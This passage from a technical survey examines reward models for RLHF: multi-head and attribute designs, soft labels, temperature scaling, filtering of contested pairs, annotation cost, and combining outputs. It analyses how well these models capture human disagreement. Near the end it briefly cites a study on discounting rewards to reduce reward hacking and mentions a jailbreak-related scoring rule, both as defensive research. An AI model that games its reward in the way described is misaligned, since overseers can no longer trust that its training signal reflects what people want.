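Zhang, Liu and colleagues also report that a 7-billion-parameter SMORM outperforms a 70-billion-parameter model trained on the same HelpSteer2 ratings, with an average of 89.0% against 88.8%. SMORM is 3.7 points better on ordinary chat, but 1.2 points worse on safety and 1.7 points worse on reasoning. Besides the ratings, it had 40,000 preference pairs and a gate trained on them. Matching a model ten times its size is still a useful result, but a 0.2-point lead is not evidence that SMORM is better. The 340-billion-parameter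 model in the same comparison remains ahead, with an average of 92.0%. The published table gives 93.7%, but it has that model's numbers in the wrong columns.

An 8-billion-parameter version matched ArmoRM on the same four categories, at 90.4%, with about one sixteenth of the training data. None of these tests compares predicted probabilities with vote shares. The theory concerns errors in preference probabilities, which is close to calibration, but the experiments measured accuracy and gold scores.

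### One head, two stages or parallel heads

*Pragma-VL* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of arranging the heads in a reward model for assistants that handle images as well as text. The single-head model predicts one overall score. The sequential model learns to score helpfulness and harmlessness, then freezes those heads and trains a small network to combine their scores. The parallel model learns the two scores and the overall score at the same time. ArmoRM's training order resembles the sequential model, and SMORM's resembles the parallel one.

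The table shows the percentage of pairs each model ranked correctly. "Gap" is the difference between the labeled scores of the two responses in a pair.

| Arrangement | Helpfulness, gap of 2 or more | Harmlessness, gap of 2 or more | Overall, gap of 2 or more | Overall, gap of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | – | – | 79.1% | 81.4% |
| Sequential | 92.6% | 87.9% | 85.5% | 86.8% |
| Parallel | 94.6% | 92.6% | 96.3% | 98.7% |

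The parallel heads beat the sequential ones by almost 11 points on overall preference, but by only 2.0 points on helpfulness and 4.7 on harmlessness. Much of the overall advantage must therefore come from how the model combines the scores.

The labels favor this design. GPT-4o rated each response for helpfulness and harmlessness and chose how much each quality should count for the prompt. The overall label combines these ratings and weights, so a model built to do the same has an advantage that it might not have in predicting human votes. The result also may not carry over to ordinary text preferences, because the data consist of image-based safety questions, on which the two qualities conflict unusually often.

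The choice of test pairs is the larger problem for contested items, because requiring a gap of 2 or more selects pairs with a clear winner and leaves out many close calls. As with SMORM, the theory defines an error in preference probabilities, but Wen and colleagues measured only accuracy for the three arrangements.

In *MOSLIM* (Zhang, Jiang and Yang, 2025), each head classifies the intensity of one preference, such as helpfulness, instead of outputting a score. A mapping function then turns the classes into a single reward.

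### Giving less weight to high-entropy rules

A model with many heads needs a way to weight them, and learning a gate requires additional preference data. In *ENCORE*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose a weighting formula that doesn't need this data. They chose ten safety rules, such as avoiding discrimination or respecting privacy, and had Llama3-70B-Instruct rate the responses in about 70,000 preference pairs on each rule. They then computed the entropy of each rule's ratings across all the responses. Rules with higher entropy predicted human preferences less accurately, and the correlation between entropy and accuracy was −0.84 on one dataset and −0.96 on the other.

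ENCORE makes each rule's weight proportional to e^(−H/2), where H is the rule's entropy. Two rules with entropies of 0.5 and 1.5 would get weights of 62% and 38%. On RewardBench's safety tasks, this weighting reached 88.5% accuracy, compared with 85.5% for equal weights and 86.0% for a learned gate. Most of the gain over equal weights came from one of the five tasks, Do Not Answer, where accuracy rose from 79.4% to 91.9%. Accuracy on the other four changed by two points or less. With a different backbone, the advantage over equal weights was larger, with accuracies of 83.1% and 77.7%.

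The correlation is striking, but it rests on ten rules, and the definition of entropy does not imply it. If the judge rates half of all responses 0 and half 1 on a rule, the rule's entropy is high for a two-value scale, yet it predicts preferences perfectly if the rejected responses are always the ones rated 0. If the judge gives every response the same rating, the rule has zero entropy and would get the largest weight, even though it cannot rank responses. Li and colleagues prove that a rule gets almost no weight in training if its ratings are unrelated to preferences. They call such a rule "maximally entropic", which confuses having high entropy with being unrelated to preferences.

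This entropy measures how one judge's ratings vary from response to response, not how much people disagree about the same response. A developer who replaced it with a measure of human disagreement would give the least weight to the qualities that people judge most differently. That might improve accuracy on consensus items, but it would remove from the reward the preferences that make other items contested.

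### Several qualities are not several people

An attribute head measures a property of the response, but whether an item is contested depends on the people judging it. Everyone may agree that a response is long and still differ on whether that is good. A verbosity head gives the response a single score, which is correct both for people who want a short answer and for people who want a thorough one, but does not show that the two groups would vote differently.

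ArmoRM's gate varies the weights by prompt and not by rater, so two users with the same prompt get the same weights, even if one cares mostly about detail and the other about simplicity. The correction for verbosity also applies to everyone. It may well remove a bias, but length is also a matter of taste, and Zhang and colleagues found that it was the most frequent cause of split votes in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Removing the advantage of longer responses therefore builds one preference about length into the model, although raters differ on it.

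In many cases the attribute labels contain no human disagreement because a model produced them. A GPT model supplied the UltraFeedback ratings behind five of ArmoRM's heads, Llama 3 supplied ENCORE's labels, and GPT-4o supplied Pragma-VL's. Wen and colleagues had GPT-4o label each response five times and used the variation to shift weight toward the quality it rated more consistently. But this variation measures only how consistent one model is, and a model can give the same rating every time to a response that people disagree about.

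People can also disagree about how a response rates on a single quality. Adding more heads trained with squared error doesn't help, because each head predicts an average rating, which hides that disagreement.

### Conflict between scores as a sign of disagreement

Attribute scores could still help predict contested items. In the Schrödinger's cat example, suppose half the raters are physics students who weight detail at 0.8 and simplicity at 0.2, and the other half are beginners with the opposite weights. The students value the detailed explanation at 0.78 and the simple one at 0.42, while the beginners' values are reversed. If the model multiplies the difference between the two values by 10 before applying the logistic function, 97% of the students and 3% of the beginners will choose the detailed explanation. Both groups would be indifferent between two middling explanations. The vote share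 is 50% for both pairs, but the attribute scores conflict only in the first pair, where one explanation scores higher on detail and the other on simplicity.

More generally, a rater's margin is the sum, over all qualities, of the rater's weight for that quality times the difference between the two responses' scores on it. This is close to the Community Notes model, with named qualities in place of a learned viewpoint factor. With two qualities whose weights add up to 1, the spread in margins across raters is

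spread = (standard deviation of the weight on detail) × |difference in detail − difference in simplicity|

The weights of 0.8 and 0.2 have a standard deviation of 0.3. The detailed explanation is 0.6 higher on detail and 0.6 lower on simplicity, so the second term is 1.2 and the spread is 0.3 × 1.2 = 0.36. This matches the two groups' margins of +0.36 and −0.36.

Attribute heads supply only the second term. If every rater has the same weights, the spread is zero however strongly the scores conflict. A correct answer with poor formatting and a wrong answer with good formatting have opposite profiles, but most people who notice the mistake will choose the correct one. Raters can also disagree when the scores don't conflict. If two responses differ only in length, and half the raters like long answers and half dislike them, the vote will split even though only one score differs. A rule that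 flags conflicting scores would wrongly flag the first pair and miss the second.

No study of these models appears to have compared conflict between attribute scores with split human votes. Two related results offer only indirect evidence. In Yadav's audit of a moderation model, averaging uncertainty over narrower questions helped to detect divisive comments, but the average does not use conflict between the answers. Wang, Huo and colleagues group a reward model's internal states by their labels for each quality and measure how far a new response lies from the center of each group. They found this distance useful as a measure of confidence in the reward, but it reflects how close a response is to the labeled groups, not whether people agree about it.

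HelpSteer2 would allow a direct test, since it has human ratings of several qualities and the individual helpfulness ratings that Zhang and colleagues used to find strongly divided pairs. A researcher could calculate the conflict between attribute scores for each held-out pair and measure how well it identifies the divided ones. This conflict score would have to beat the AUROC of 0.648 that their rating classifier reached. It should also beat the total difference between the two responses' attribute scores, regardless of which response scores higher on each attribute, because responses that differ greatly may divide people more often.

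Predicting how many people will disagree requires an estimate of how the weights vary between raters. If a dataset records who cast each vote, a researcher could fit a separate set of weights to each rater's choices. Few raters cast enough votes to determine 19 weights, so it would be better to merge overlapping heads first. The researcher could then average the raters' predicted choices to predict the vote share for a new pair, and check that prediction against the votes of people left out of the fitting.

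## Soft labels, filtering and rescaling: how far a single output can be calibrated

A developer who only wants predicted preferences to match vote shares may not need a second output. A single score can give a divisive pair a small margin and a near-unanimous pair a large one. However, no set of scores can fit some vote patterns, such as those produced when a minority ranks several responses in the reverse of the majority's order. The simpler options are to train on softer labels, rescale the margins afterwards, or leave contested pairs out of training. A multi-headed model has to outperform these methods to justify its extra outputs.

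### Softer labels

In the anchor study, switching from hard to soft labels alone improved a single-score model's Brier score on human votes. Soft labels also seem to work better when they come from real votes than when they are synthetic. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) tested this on image classifiers. On images that people labeled differently, classifiers trained on human soft labels came closer to the human distribution than those trained on the original or synthetic labels. On images that people labeled the same way, the classifiers trained on human soft labels mostly did about as well as those trained on majority labels.

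Soft labels help less when each item has few votes. For *Crowd-Calibrator*, Khurana, Nalisnick and colleagues (2024) trained hate-speech classifiers on posts with one to five ratings each. Soft labels improved calibration only slightly, and the classifiers stayed confident about many posts that had divided the raters. The researchers suspect that so few ratings are not enough to represent what a crowd thinks. The softmax they applied to the vote counts also blurred the difference between agreement and disagreement, because it gives a post with a single "offensive" vote the same target (73%) as a post with two votes for "offensive" and one against.

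In *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained 60 small reward models on about 100,000 pairs, using either hard or soft labels. They kept the soft labels with their own pairs, shuffled them among pairs from the same source, or gave every pair its source's average. With Bradley-Terry training, average margins were 90% as large as under hard labels when the soft labels stayed with their own pairs, 82% when shuffled and 83% when averaged. Accuracy stayed within one point of the hard-label models throughout.

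The logistic function explains much of this difference. Labels of 0.95 and 0.65 correspond to margins of 2.94 and 0.62, which average 1.78. If both pairs get the average label of 0.80, each margin is 1.39. Shuffling has a similar effect, because the model cannot predict which pair will get which label. The larger margins without shuffling therefore suggest that the models learned something about individual pairs, which accuracy alone would not have revealed. But the soft labels came from another model's predictions mixed with hard labels, not from votes, so the experiment does not show that the margins moved closer to vote shares.

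### Graded judgments and margin terms

Raters can also supply softer labels directly by grading how strongly they prefer one response to another. Developers often throw this information away. According to *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024), the Llama 3 team collected four levels of preference strength, then merged the top two and discarded the rest. Liu and colleagues instead convert each grade into a number between 0 and 1, such as 0.75 for "slightly better", and use it as the soft label.

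Their theory assumes that the grades average out to the vote share. Graded labels then have the same ideal solution as binary ones but contain less noise. Suppose 80% of people prefer A. A binary label is 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, so its variance is 0.16. If raters can also call a tie, a label that is 1 with probability 0.6 and 0.5 with probability 0.4 has the same average but a variance of 0.06. In the experiments, reward models trained on finer grades were more accurate, both on data like the training set and on other data. Replacing some pairs with tied ones also helped.

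The assumption about averages is hard to satisfy. If every rater slightly prefers A, the vote share is 100%, but the average grade is 0.75. Liu and colleagues propose telling raters that "slightly better" means that 75% of the population would prefer the response. Raters then forecast other people's preferences instead of reporting their own, and such forecasts can be biased. If 60% of raters prefer A, and everyone assumes that 75% of people share their own taste, the average forecast for A is 55%. Adding raters would not remove this error. Average grades, like vote shares, do not distinguish a group of indifferent raters from a divided one.

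Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, changed the loss and used a language model in place of extra raters. They had Llama-3-70B judge each training pair ten times and computed a margin term, c, which is 1 if all ten judgments agree and 0 if they split evenly. The loss for a pair is −log σ(m − c), where m is the labeled winner's score minus the loser's. When m is 2, the loss is 0.13 if c is 0 and 0.31 if c is 1, so training pushes the two scores further apart in unanimous pairs.

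To test the result, three people estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each response in 150 pairs. The table compares their average estimates with the predictions of an existing reward model and one trained with the margin term.

| Test pairs | Number | Correlation, existing model | Correlation, margin term | Average error, existing model | Average error, margin term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
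| Several acceptable answers | 106 | 0.572 | 0.626 | 0.263 | 0.234 |
| One correct answer | 44 | 0.802 | 0.799 | 0.163 | 0.158 |
| From PRISM | 25 | 0.472 | 0.658 | 0.275 | 0.205 |
| From UltraFeedback | 25 | 0.248 | 0.277 | 0.255 | 0.270 |

The improvement is mostly on prompts with several acceptable answers, as it should be. It is small, though, and the margin term may not have caused it. Padmakumar and colleagues trained their own model and chose the best of several learning rates, while the existing model was a public download. A model trained the same way with c set to zero would have been a fairer comparison. The test also measures agreement with guesses about votes rather than with the votes themselves.

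Even in theory, the margin term is a poor way to calibrate the model. Suppose 80% of people prefer A, the ten judgments reflect this exactly (so c is 0.6), and the training labels are individual votes. The loss is then lowest at a reward difference of 1.81, which predicts that 86% prefer A. Ordinary Bradley-Terry training on the same votes would predict 80%. For the most contested pairs, c is zero and the loss is the ordinary one, so the term does not lower the model's confidence on them.

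### Dividing the margin by a constant

Temperature scaling leaves the trained model alone and divides every margin by a constant, T:

P(A over B) = σ((r_A − r_B) / T)

A developer chooses the temperature T that gives the lowest loss on held-out pairs. A temperature above 1 makes predictions less confident, and one below 1 makes them more confident. For example, a prediction of 90% corresponds to a margin of 2.20. With T at 2, the margin becomes 1.10 and the prediction becomes 75%. The odds fall from 9:1 to their square root, 3:1. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that applications that depend on a reward model's confidence, such as safety filters, need a calibration step of this kind.

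A single temperature cannot make the model more confident about consensus items and less confident about contested ones. If a model predicts 80% for every pair, and half the pairs are consensus items and half are contested, rescaling with one temperature still gives every pair the same prediction.

| Type of pair | Vote share | Original prediction | Temperature it needs | Prediction at T = 1.26 |
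|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 95% | 80% | 0.47 | 75% |
| Contested | 55% | 80% | 6.9 | 75% |

The best single temperature is 1.26. It makes the model perfectly calibrated on average, but every prediction is still wrong by 20 points, and the mean squared error falls only from 0.043 to 0.040. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026), which applies such methods to models that score steps of reasoning, notes that temperature scaling preserves the original ranking. It also describes isotonic regression, which is more flexible because it fits any curve that never falls as the original prediction rises. But isotonic regression also gives the same answer for two pairs with the same margin.

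A mean-and-variance model in effect learns a separate temperature for each pair, because it divides the difference in means by the combined spread. It therefore improves on temperature scaling only if it can predict from the text which pairs need a higher temperature. A single-score model trained on soft labels can use the same information to shrink the difference between the two scores.

### Three sources of improvement

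Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, measured how much of the improvement in matching human votes comes from rescaling and how much from training on the votes. They studied text classifiers, not reward models. Their main dataset has 9,553 bullying comments from Instagram, which five raters each graded as mild, moderate or severe. The researchers set aside any "not cyberbullying" votes. All five raters chose the same grade for only 4.1% of comments.

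They started with a classifier trained on majority labels and improved it in steps. The error in the table is the Brier score against the raters' distribution, summed over the three grades. Even a perfect model would have an error of about 0.069, because five votes are only a sample of opinion. The last column shows how much of the gap between 0.294 and 0.069 each version closes.

| Version | Error | Gap closed |
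|---|---|---|
| Trained on majority labels | 0.294 | 0% |
| With temperature scaling | 0.182 | 50% |
| With a richer map fitted to majority labels | 0.164 | 58% |
| With a map fitted to the raters' distributions | 0.144 | 67% |
| Trained on the distributions, then mapped | 0.137 | 70% |

The map has 12 parameters and converts the classifier's three probabilities into three new ones. For instance, it can move probability from "mild" to "moderate" throughout the dataset. Fitting it to one vote per comment worked as well as fitting it to all five votes. The original classifier was badly overconfident, so temperature scaling made the largest difference, even though it used only majority labels.

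The researchers repeated the main steps on two other datasets. EPIC asks whether a text is ironic, and ConvAbuse grades abuse on five levels.

| Dataset | Temperature scaling | Map fitted to distributions | Training on distributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram comments | 50% | 67% | 70% |
| EPIC | 63% | 63% | 67% |
| ConvAbuse | 27% | 22% | 32% |

Temperature scaling accounts for most of the improvement on every dataset, but on ConvAbuse it closes only about a quarter of the gap, and all the steps together close only a third. The map improves results further only on the Instagram comments.

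The small contribution from training, 3 to 5 points more than the best earlier step, also depends on the order of the steps. On the Instagram comments, the classifier trained on distributions had an error of 0.155 before any rescaling, which closes 62% of the gap. If the researchers had put training first, it would have accounted for most of the improvement, and rescaling would have added 8 points. Training on votes and rescaling afterwards are largely substitutes because both correct the same overconfidence, but rescaling takes less compute.

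Changing the training target mattered far more than changing the architecture. The main classifier makes two yes-or-no decisions (worse than mild, and severe), each with its own head. Training it on vote distributions instead of majority labels lowered its error from 0.294 to 0.155, while an ordinary classifier with one three-way output, also trained on distributions, had an error of 0.157. After rescaling, their errors were 0.137 and 0.136. Training on labels softened by a fixed rule, without using the votes, gave an error of 0.143 after rescaling, so most of the benefit did not require knowing how raters split on each comment.

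This finding counts against adding heads for their own sake, but not against a separate output for disagreement. Both classifiers already predict a probability for each grade, so neither comparison is between a model that can represent spread and one that cannot.

### Better probabilities, same blind spot

Rescaling moved the model's predictions closer to the votes across the whole dataset, but it barely helped to find the contested comments. When Bisharat and colleagues used the uncertainty of the model's predictions to detect these comments, the AUROC was 0.54 before rescaling and still close to chance afterwards.

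The models also did worst on unanimous comments, with errors of 0.32 to 0.34, compared with 0.06 to 0.07 on comments that split 3 to 2. The researchers conclude that models trained on soft labels are too cautious where raters agree. Some of this pattern would appear even with a perfect model. If every comment divided people 60 to 40 between two grades, about 9% of comments would get five identical votes by chance. A correct prediction of 60% would have an error of at least 0.32 on those comments, and zero on comments that split 3 to 2 in the expected direction.

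A single predicted distribution also does not show who disagrees. Men and women called similar shares of the EPIC texts ironic (32% and 30%), but the majority of men and the majority of women chose different labels for 26% of the texts. Training on distributions slightly improved the model's match with both groups' votes, but it still matched women's votes less well than men's, and the gap did not narrow.

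### What would have to hold for reward models

The result can transfer only if the reward model is overconfident, because temperature scaling corrects overconfidence. Some reward models are overconfident, such as the single-score models trained on HelpSteer3 in the anchor study. But the Bradley-Terry model that Zhang and colleagues trained on every MultiPref vote showed little sign of overconfidence, so temperature scaling would have little to correct.

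The map would lose its extra flexibility when comparing two responses. Swapping responses A and B must turn a prediction of 70% into 30%, and the only maps of this type that meet that condition are temperature scalings. The 17 points that the map added on the Instagram comments came partly from moving probability between named grades, so we shouldn't expect a similar gain here. EPIC is the closer analogy because it also has two possible answers, and the map added nothing there.

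The held-out votes would also have to come from prompts and responses like those the model will score later. Reinforcement learning changes the responses, so a temperature that fits at the start of training may no longer fit at the end. MultiPref and HelpSteer2 include the votes needed to run the same steps on a reward model. That test should compare a dual-signal model with a temperature-scaled soft-label model, not with an uncorrected model trained on majority labels.

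### Training only on agreement

Filtering instead removes the pairs on which raters disagree. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argued against filtering too heavily. They trained reward models on four sets of 2,000 comparisons between summaries. The set with the lowest agreement produced the least accurate model, but a set with a range of agreement produced a more accurate model than the set with the highest agreement.

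Agreement also affected which qualities the models rewarded. The high-agreement model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.75 with experts' ratings of factual consistency, but only 0.35 with ratings of coherence. The mixed model's scores had correlations of 0.35 with factual consistency and 0.54 with coherence. Raters may agree most readily when one summary has an obvious fault, so a model trained only on such pairs has little chance to learn finer distinctions.

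Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, filtered preference pairs without collecting extra votes. They trained an initial reward model, kept the pairs with the largest margins and trained again on those. Keeping 40% to 60% of the data gave the best results. GPT-4 compared the resulting language models' answers with the preferred answers in the dataset, and the model based on Llama-2-7B won 89.8% of the time with filtering and 80.1% without. The 89.8% figure is the best of several filtering levels on the same test, so it probably overstates the gain.

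They also report higher "calibrated accuracy" after filtering, but actual accuracy hardly changed. Calibrated accuracy is the average probability that the model gives to the preferred response, so it measures confidence. On a pair that splits 60 to 40, a correct prediction of 60% scores 0.52 on average, while an overconfident prediction of 100% scores 0.60. A margin filter may also fail to remove the contested pairs. In the MultiPref and HelpSteer2 study, a regression model's margins were larger on pairs with strongly opposed preferences than on ties, so a filter based on those margins would tend to drop ties first.

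Yin and Shi (2026), in *From Individual to Common*, give the clearest account of what filtering gains. Their Donkey dataset has 10,000 pairs of subtly different responses written by GPT-4o. Two reward models, ArmoRM and a Skywork model, each chose the better response in every pair, and they agreed on about 63% of the pairs. Yin and Shi call the judgments that agreed consensus signals and the rest individual signals. They then trained a 2-billion-parameter language model on different selections of the pairs, without an intermediate reward model. The score below is its average on two chat benchmarks.

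| Training data | Pairs | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 42.6 |
| Random labels | 10,000 | 46.4 |
| ArmoRM's labels, reduced set | 6,000 | 52.0 |
| Skywork's labels, reduced set | 6,000 | 52.1 |
| Consensus pairs | 6,000 | 55.9 |
| Consensus pairs, plus the rest with random labels | 10,000 | 54.6 |
| ArmoRM's labels | 10,000 | 54.7 |
| Skywork's labels | 10,000 | 56.4 |

Training on consensus pairs scored almost four points higher than training on the same number of pairs labeled by one judge, and nearly matched the best result on the full dataset. Yin and Shi argue that individual signals still contain some information, because Skywork's labels on the disputed pairs beat random ones. ArmoRM's labels did not, at 54.7 and 54.6. Filtering reduces training but not labeling, since both judges must score all 10,000 pairs to determine which to keep. Requiring agreement from a third and fourth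 judge cut the data to 4,000 and 3,000 pairs and lowered performance on one of the benchmarks, which Yin and Shi attribute to the smaller amount of data.

Agreement between two judges is also limited evidence of consensus, because two judges choosing at random would agree on half the pairs. If a shared factor determined both judges' choices on some pairs and they chose at random on the rest, 63% agreement would mean that the factor applied to only about 26% of pairs. More than half of the "consensus" pairs would then be coincidences. And since the judges are reward models, their disagreements do not show which pairs people would disagree about.

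Filtering may therefore be a good way to train a language model on a small budget, but it removes the information a dual-signal model needs. Once only unanimous pairs remain, soft labels are identical to hard ones, and the model never trains on a contested pair. Given two answers about disciplining a pet, it will apply whatever it learned from clear-cut cases, perhaps with great confidence. Temperature scaling on similarly filtered data would not reveal the problem, because the held-out pairs would be unanimous too. A developer who filters can still keep the removed pairs and their votes, and use them to fit the temperature or to train a separate output for disagreement.

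## What these designs cost, from annotation to the training reward

An output that predicts disagreement has to learn from pairs that several people have judged. Halving the standard error of a vote share takes four times as many votes. On an evenly divided pair, the standard error is 25 percentage points with four raters and still 10 points with 25. Four raters would be unanimous about such a pair one time in eight, and ten raters only about once in 500 times, but collecting ten votes on each of 10,000 pairs takes 100,000 judgments.

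### How many votes are enough

Kohli measured how quickly extra votes stop helping by training the same small classifier on ChaosNLI with 3, 5, 10, 20, 50 or all 100 votes per item. Kohli also trained a baseline on majority labels alone. Kohli then compared the predictions for new items with the 100 votes on those items, using two measures. KL divergence shows how closely the predictions match the votes. The correlation between prediction entropy and vote entropy is high when the model is least certain about the items that divide people most.

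Kohli repeated the experiment on DICES, a set of 990 chatbot conversations, each rated safe or unsafe by at least 58 people. The table shows how much of the gain from the full set of votes remains with each smaller number of votes.

| Votes per item | ChaosNLI, matching the votes | ChaosNLI, ranking by disagreement | DICES, matching the votes | DICES, ranking by disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
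| 3 | 81% | 51% | 90% | 62% |
| 5 | 85% | 62% | 93% | 69% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% | 96% | 83% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% | 97% | 90% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% | 98% | 93% |

Matching the votes depends mainly on the largest share, which a few votes estimate fairly well. Ranking items by disagreement also depends on the smaller shares, so it improves more slowly as votes are added. This is a drawback for dual-signal models, whose second output is meant to rank items this way. MultiPref has four votes per pair, and with four votes, about a third or more of the ranking gain is still missing in both experiments.

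Both tasks ask people to classify a text, so the exact numbers may not carry over to preference pairs. Kohli used all 100 votes per validation item to decide when to stop training, which a developer with a small budget couldn't do. The number of items stayed fixed, so the study does not show whether a developer should buy more pairs or more votes per pair.

The number of votes needed per pair probably differs between training and testing. During training, the network learns from many similar pairs, so errors in individual vote shares partly cancel. Testing whether the model finds contested items requires knowing which items are contested, and four votes often give the wrong answer. A developer could therefore buy four votes for each of 10,000 training pairs and 25 for each of 500 test pairs. The test set would need 12,500 votes, less than a third of the 40,000 needed for training.

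Kohli also tried a method that needs no extra votes, which softens every majority label by the same amount. Its best setting achieved more than half of the gain in matching the votes but almost none of the gain in ranking items by how contested they are. A developer who wants only less overconfident probabilities can therefore get much of the benefit without extra votes, but one who wants to find contested items has to collect them.

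Few votes also bias any output trained directly on the observed spread. The vote share p̂ from n raters is right on average, but the observed spread p̂(1 − p̂) averages only (1 − 1/n) times the true value, which is a quarter too low with four votes. Multiplying by n/(n − 1) removes the bias. HelpSteer2 pairs have three to five raters, so without this correction, pairs with five votes would look more divisive than equally contested pairs with three.

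### Individual votes, ratings and machine labels

Storing individual votes costs almost nothing, but a developer who keeps only the merged label must pay full price again to recollect them. A useful record holds the choice, its strength, any tie or abstention, and an anonymous rater code, which lets the developer repeat questions to the same rater or fit a model of raters' viewpoints. Kohli warns against methods that estimate each rater's reliability and infer a single true label, because they treat dissent as error and remove the information a disagreement output needs.

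Attribute ratings take more work than comparisons, because a rater who scores two responses on five qualities gives ten ratings instead of making one choice. Developers can reduce this work. SMORM's shared backbone learned from preferences and ratings in different datasets, and the anchored model beat nearly all its baselines on RewardBench with half of its anchor labels.

Language models can rate qualities such as correctness far more cheaply than people can, but their repeated answers can't replace human votes as a measure of how much people disagree. Developers can reasonably use models to label those qualities and spend the human annotation budget on votes. A developer who also wants a model's estimate of disagreement can check its accuracy on a sample of pairs with many human votes each.

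### Heads, adapters and whole models

A linear head on a backbone whose internal state has 4,096 numbers adds 4,097 parameters, one weight for each number and a constant. Twenty such heads add about 82,000, or 0.001% of an 8-billion-parameter model. Ensembles can add many more parameters, depending on how much of the network their members share.

An adapter, the middle option, adds small trainable matrices to the layers of a frozen network. The most common kind is LoRA. The table compares five-member ensembles on a backbone with the dimensions of Llama-3-8B, with each parameter stored in two bytes. The adapters have a rank of 16, a setting that determines their size.

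| Ensemble | Added parameters | Memory for weights | Passes through the backbone per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five linear heads | about 20,000 | 16 GB | 1 |
| Five adapters | about 210 million | 16.4 GB | 5 |
| Five separate models | 32 billion | 80 GB | 5 |

Adapters save memory but not computation, because each one changes the backbone's internal state and so needs its own pass. This limited the experiments in *RewardUQ*, which tested heads on backbones of up to 32 billion parameters, but adapters and dropout only on backbones of up to 4 billion. Dropout estimates uncertainty by randomly switching off parts of the network.

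The same study found that training just the heads works well only on a suitable backbone. On Skywork models already tuned for reward modeling with about 26 million preference pairs, a Bayesian head or an ensemble of heads did well. On general-purpose models, both did worse than adapters and dropout, which also train the layers below. The saving therefore depends on a good reward model that someone else has already trained.

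A Bayesian head needs one additional matrix, with 16.8 million entries for this backbone. Updating it can take a lot of computation because each comparison's weight depends on the current prediction. A 50% prediction gives a weight of 0.25, and a 90% prediction gives 0.09. *RewardUQ* leaves out these weights so that new votes can be added to the matrix without reweighting earlier ones. This is faster, but it treats every comparison as equally informative.

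Judging by measured running times, memory is probably a bigger obstacle than scoring time. *DARC* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that chooses among a language model's responses by both their scores and the estimated disagreement about them. The method estimates disagreement by also scoring several slightly altered versions of each response. Generating 16 responses with an 8-billion-parameter model and scoring them took 9.49 seconds. Scoring four altered versions of each response added 1.5% to that time, eight added 2.0% and sixteen added 3.1%, because generating the responses took nearly all the time.

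Adding four more reward models of the same size would require about as much extra scoring as adding four altered versions, so the overhead might also be only 1% or 2%. But the weights of five such models alone need 80 GB, and the test ran on a card with 32 GB. The published breakdown lists generation and scoring, so the overhead would be much larger if a language model had to write every altered version.

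### Training two outputs and keeping them calibrated

Adding heads also adds losses, which the developer has to weight, and the right weights depend on the units of the labels. Suppose a model learns from preferences with cross-entropy and from ratings with squared error. Converting the ratings from a 1-to-5 scale to a 0-to-1 scale divides every rating error by 4 and every squared error by 16. Unless the developer raises the rating loss's weight to compensate, the ratings will have much less influence on the shared backbone, although they contain the same information.

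The losses can also require conflicting changes to the backbone. Freezing it prevents this, but then the heads can use only the information that the backbone already extracts. Interference isn't inevitable, since SMORM's preference head became more accurate when it shared a backbone with attribute heads, and Pragma-VL's parallel heads were more accurate than its sequential ones. Training each head alone on the same data would show whether the joint version does worse.

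Each output needs its own validation, because the version with the best preference accuracy may predict disagreement poorly. *RewardUQ* first discards settings with a calibration error above 0.05, or above 0.01 for the bounds, and then ranks the rest. Developers could choose a dual-signal model similarly, discarding versions with too much error in their predicted vote shares and then ranking the rest by how well they detect disagreement.

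Reinforcement learning then changes the responses that the reward model has to score, so both outputs can lose their calibration. A developer can check them with relatively few new votes on current responses. If two people judge each of 1,000 new pairs, the fraction of pairs on which they differ estimates the average of 2p(1 − p), where p is the true vote share, with a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. If the model's predictions imply that two raters will differ on 20% of pairs and they differ on 35%, the model is underestimating disagreement. One vote per pair could not show this directly. This check doesn't measure disagreement on individual pairs, so the developer would still need a smaller set of pairs with many votes each.

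### One reward from two outputs

Reinforcement learning maximizes a single number, so a developer whose reward model has two outputs has to combine them or ignore one. The simplest choice is to train on the mean and use the disagreement output only for monitoring. Another is to lower the reward when there is disagreement. The quantile rule for jailbreaks did this by scoring each response at the low end of its distribution.

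Zou and colleagues use a smoother penalty called the entropic value:

V = −(1/β) × log(average of e^(−βr))

Here r is one person's rating and β sets the strength of the penalty. This β is unrelated to the coefficient that limits drift in reinforcement learning. The exponential gives low ratings extra weight, so V equals the mean rating only if everyone gives the same rating, and is otherwise lower.

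Suppose nine people rate one answer 9 out of 10 and a tenth rates it 1, while all ten rate another answer 6.

| Rule | Answer with nine 9s and a 1 | Answer with ten 6s |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 8.2 | 6.0 |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | 5.8 | 6.0 |
| Entropic value, β = 0.1 | 7.8 | 6.0 |
| Entropic value, β = 1 | 3.3 | 6.0 |

The choice between the answers depends on the rule, its strength and the reward's scale. Multiplying all ratings by ten has the same effect on the choice as multiplying β by ten, so a developer who takes β from a paper without matching its reward scale could get a very different policy.

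A penalty can serve two purposes, which call for different amounts. The first is to account for uncertainty about the mean rating. If ratings have a standard deviation of 2, the mean of four ratings has a standard error of 1 and the mean of a hundred has one of 0.2, so this penalty should shrink as ratings arrive. The second is to avoid responses that some people strongly dislike, and this penalty should stay however many people rate them. Zou and colleagues derive a rule from each argument and note that the two are distinct, although both lower the scores of divisive responses.

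*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) combines the two kinds of uncertainty during training. The method lowers the reward where several networks give different value estimates or where annotators disagree, and it reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6% in grid worlds and simulated robot tasks. But the annotators were synthetic, and the method assumes that the reward's error grows with their disagreement. That assumption makes sense if annotators are noisy observers of one true reward, but on a contested item, each rating may be accurate for the person who gave it.

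### DARC

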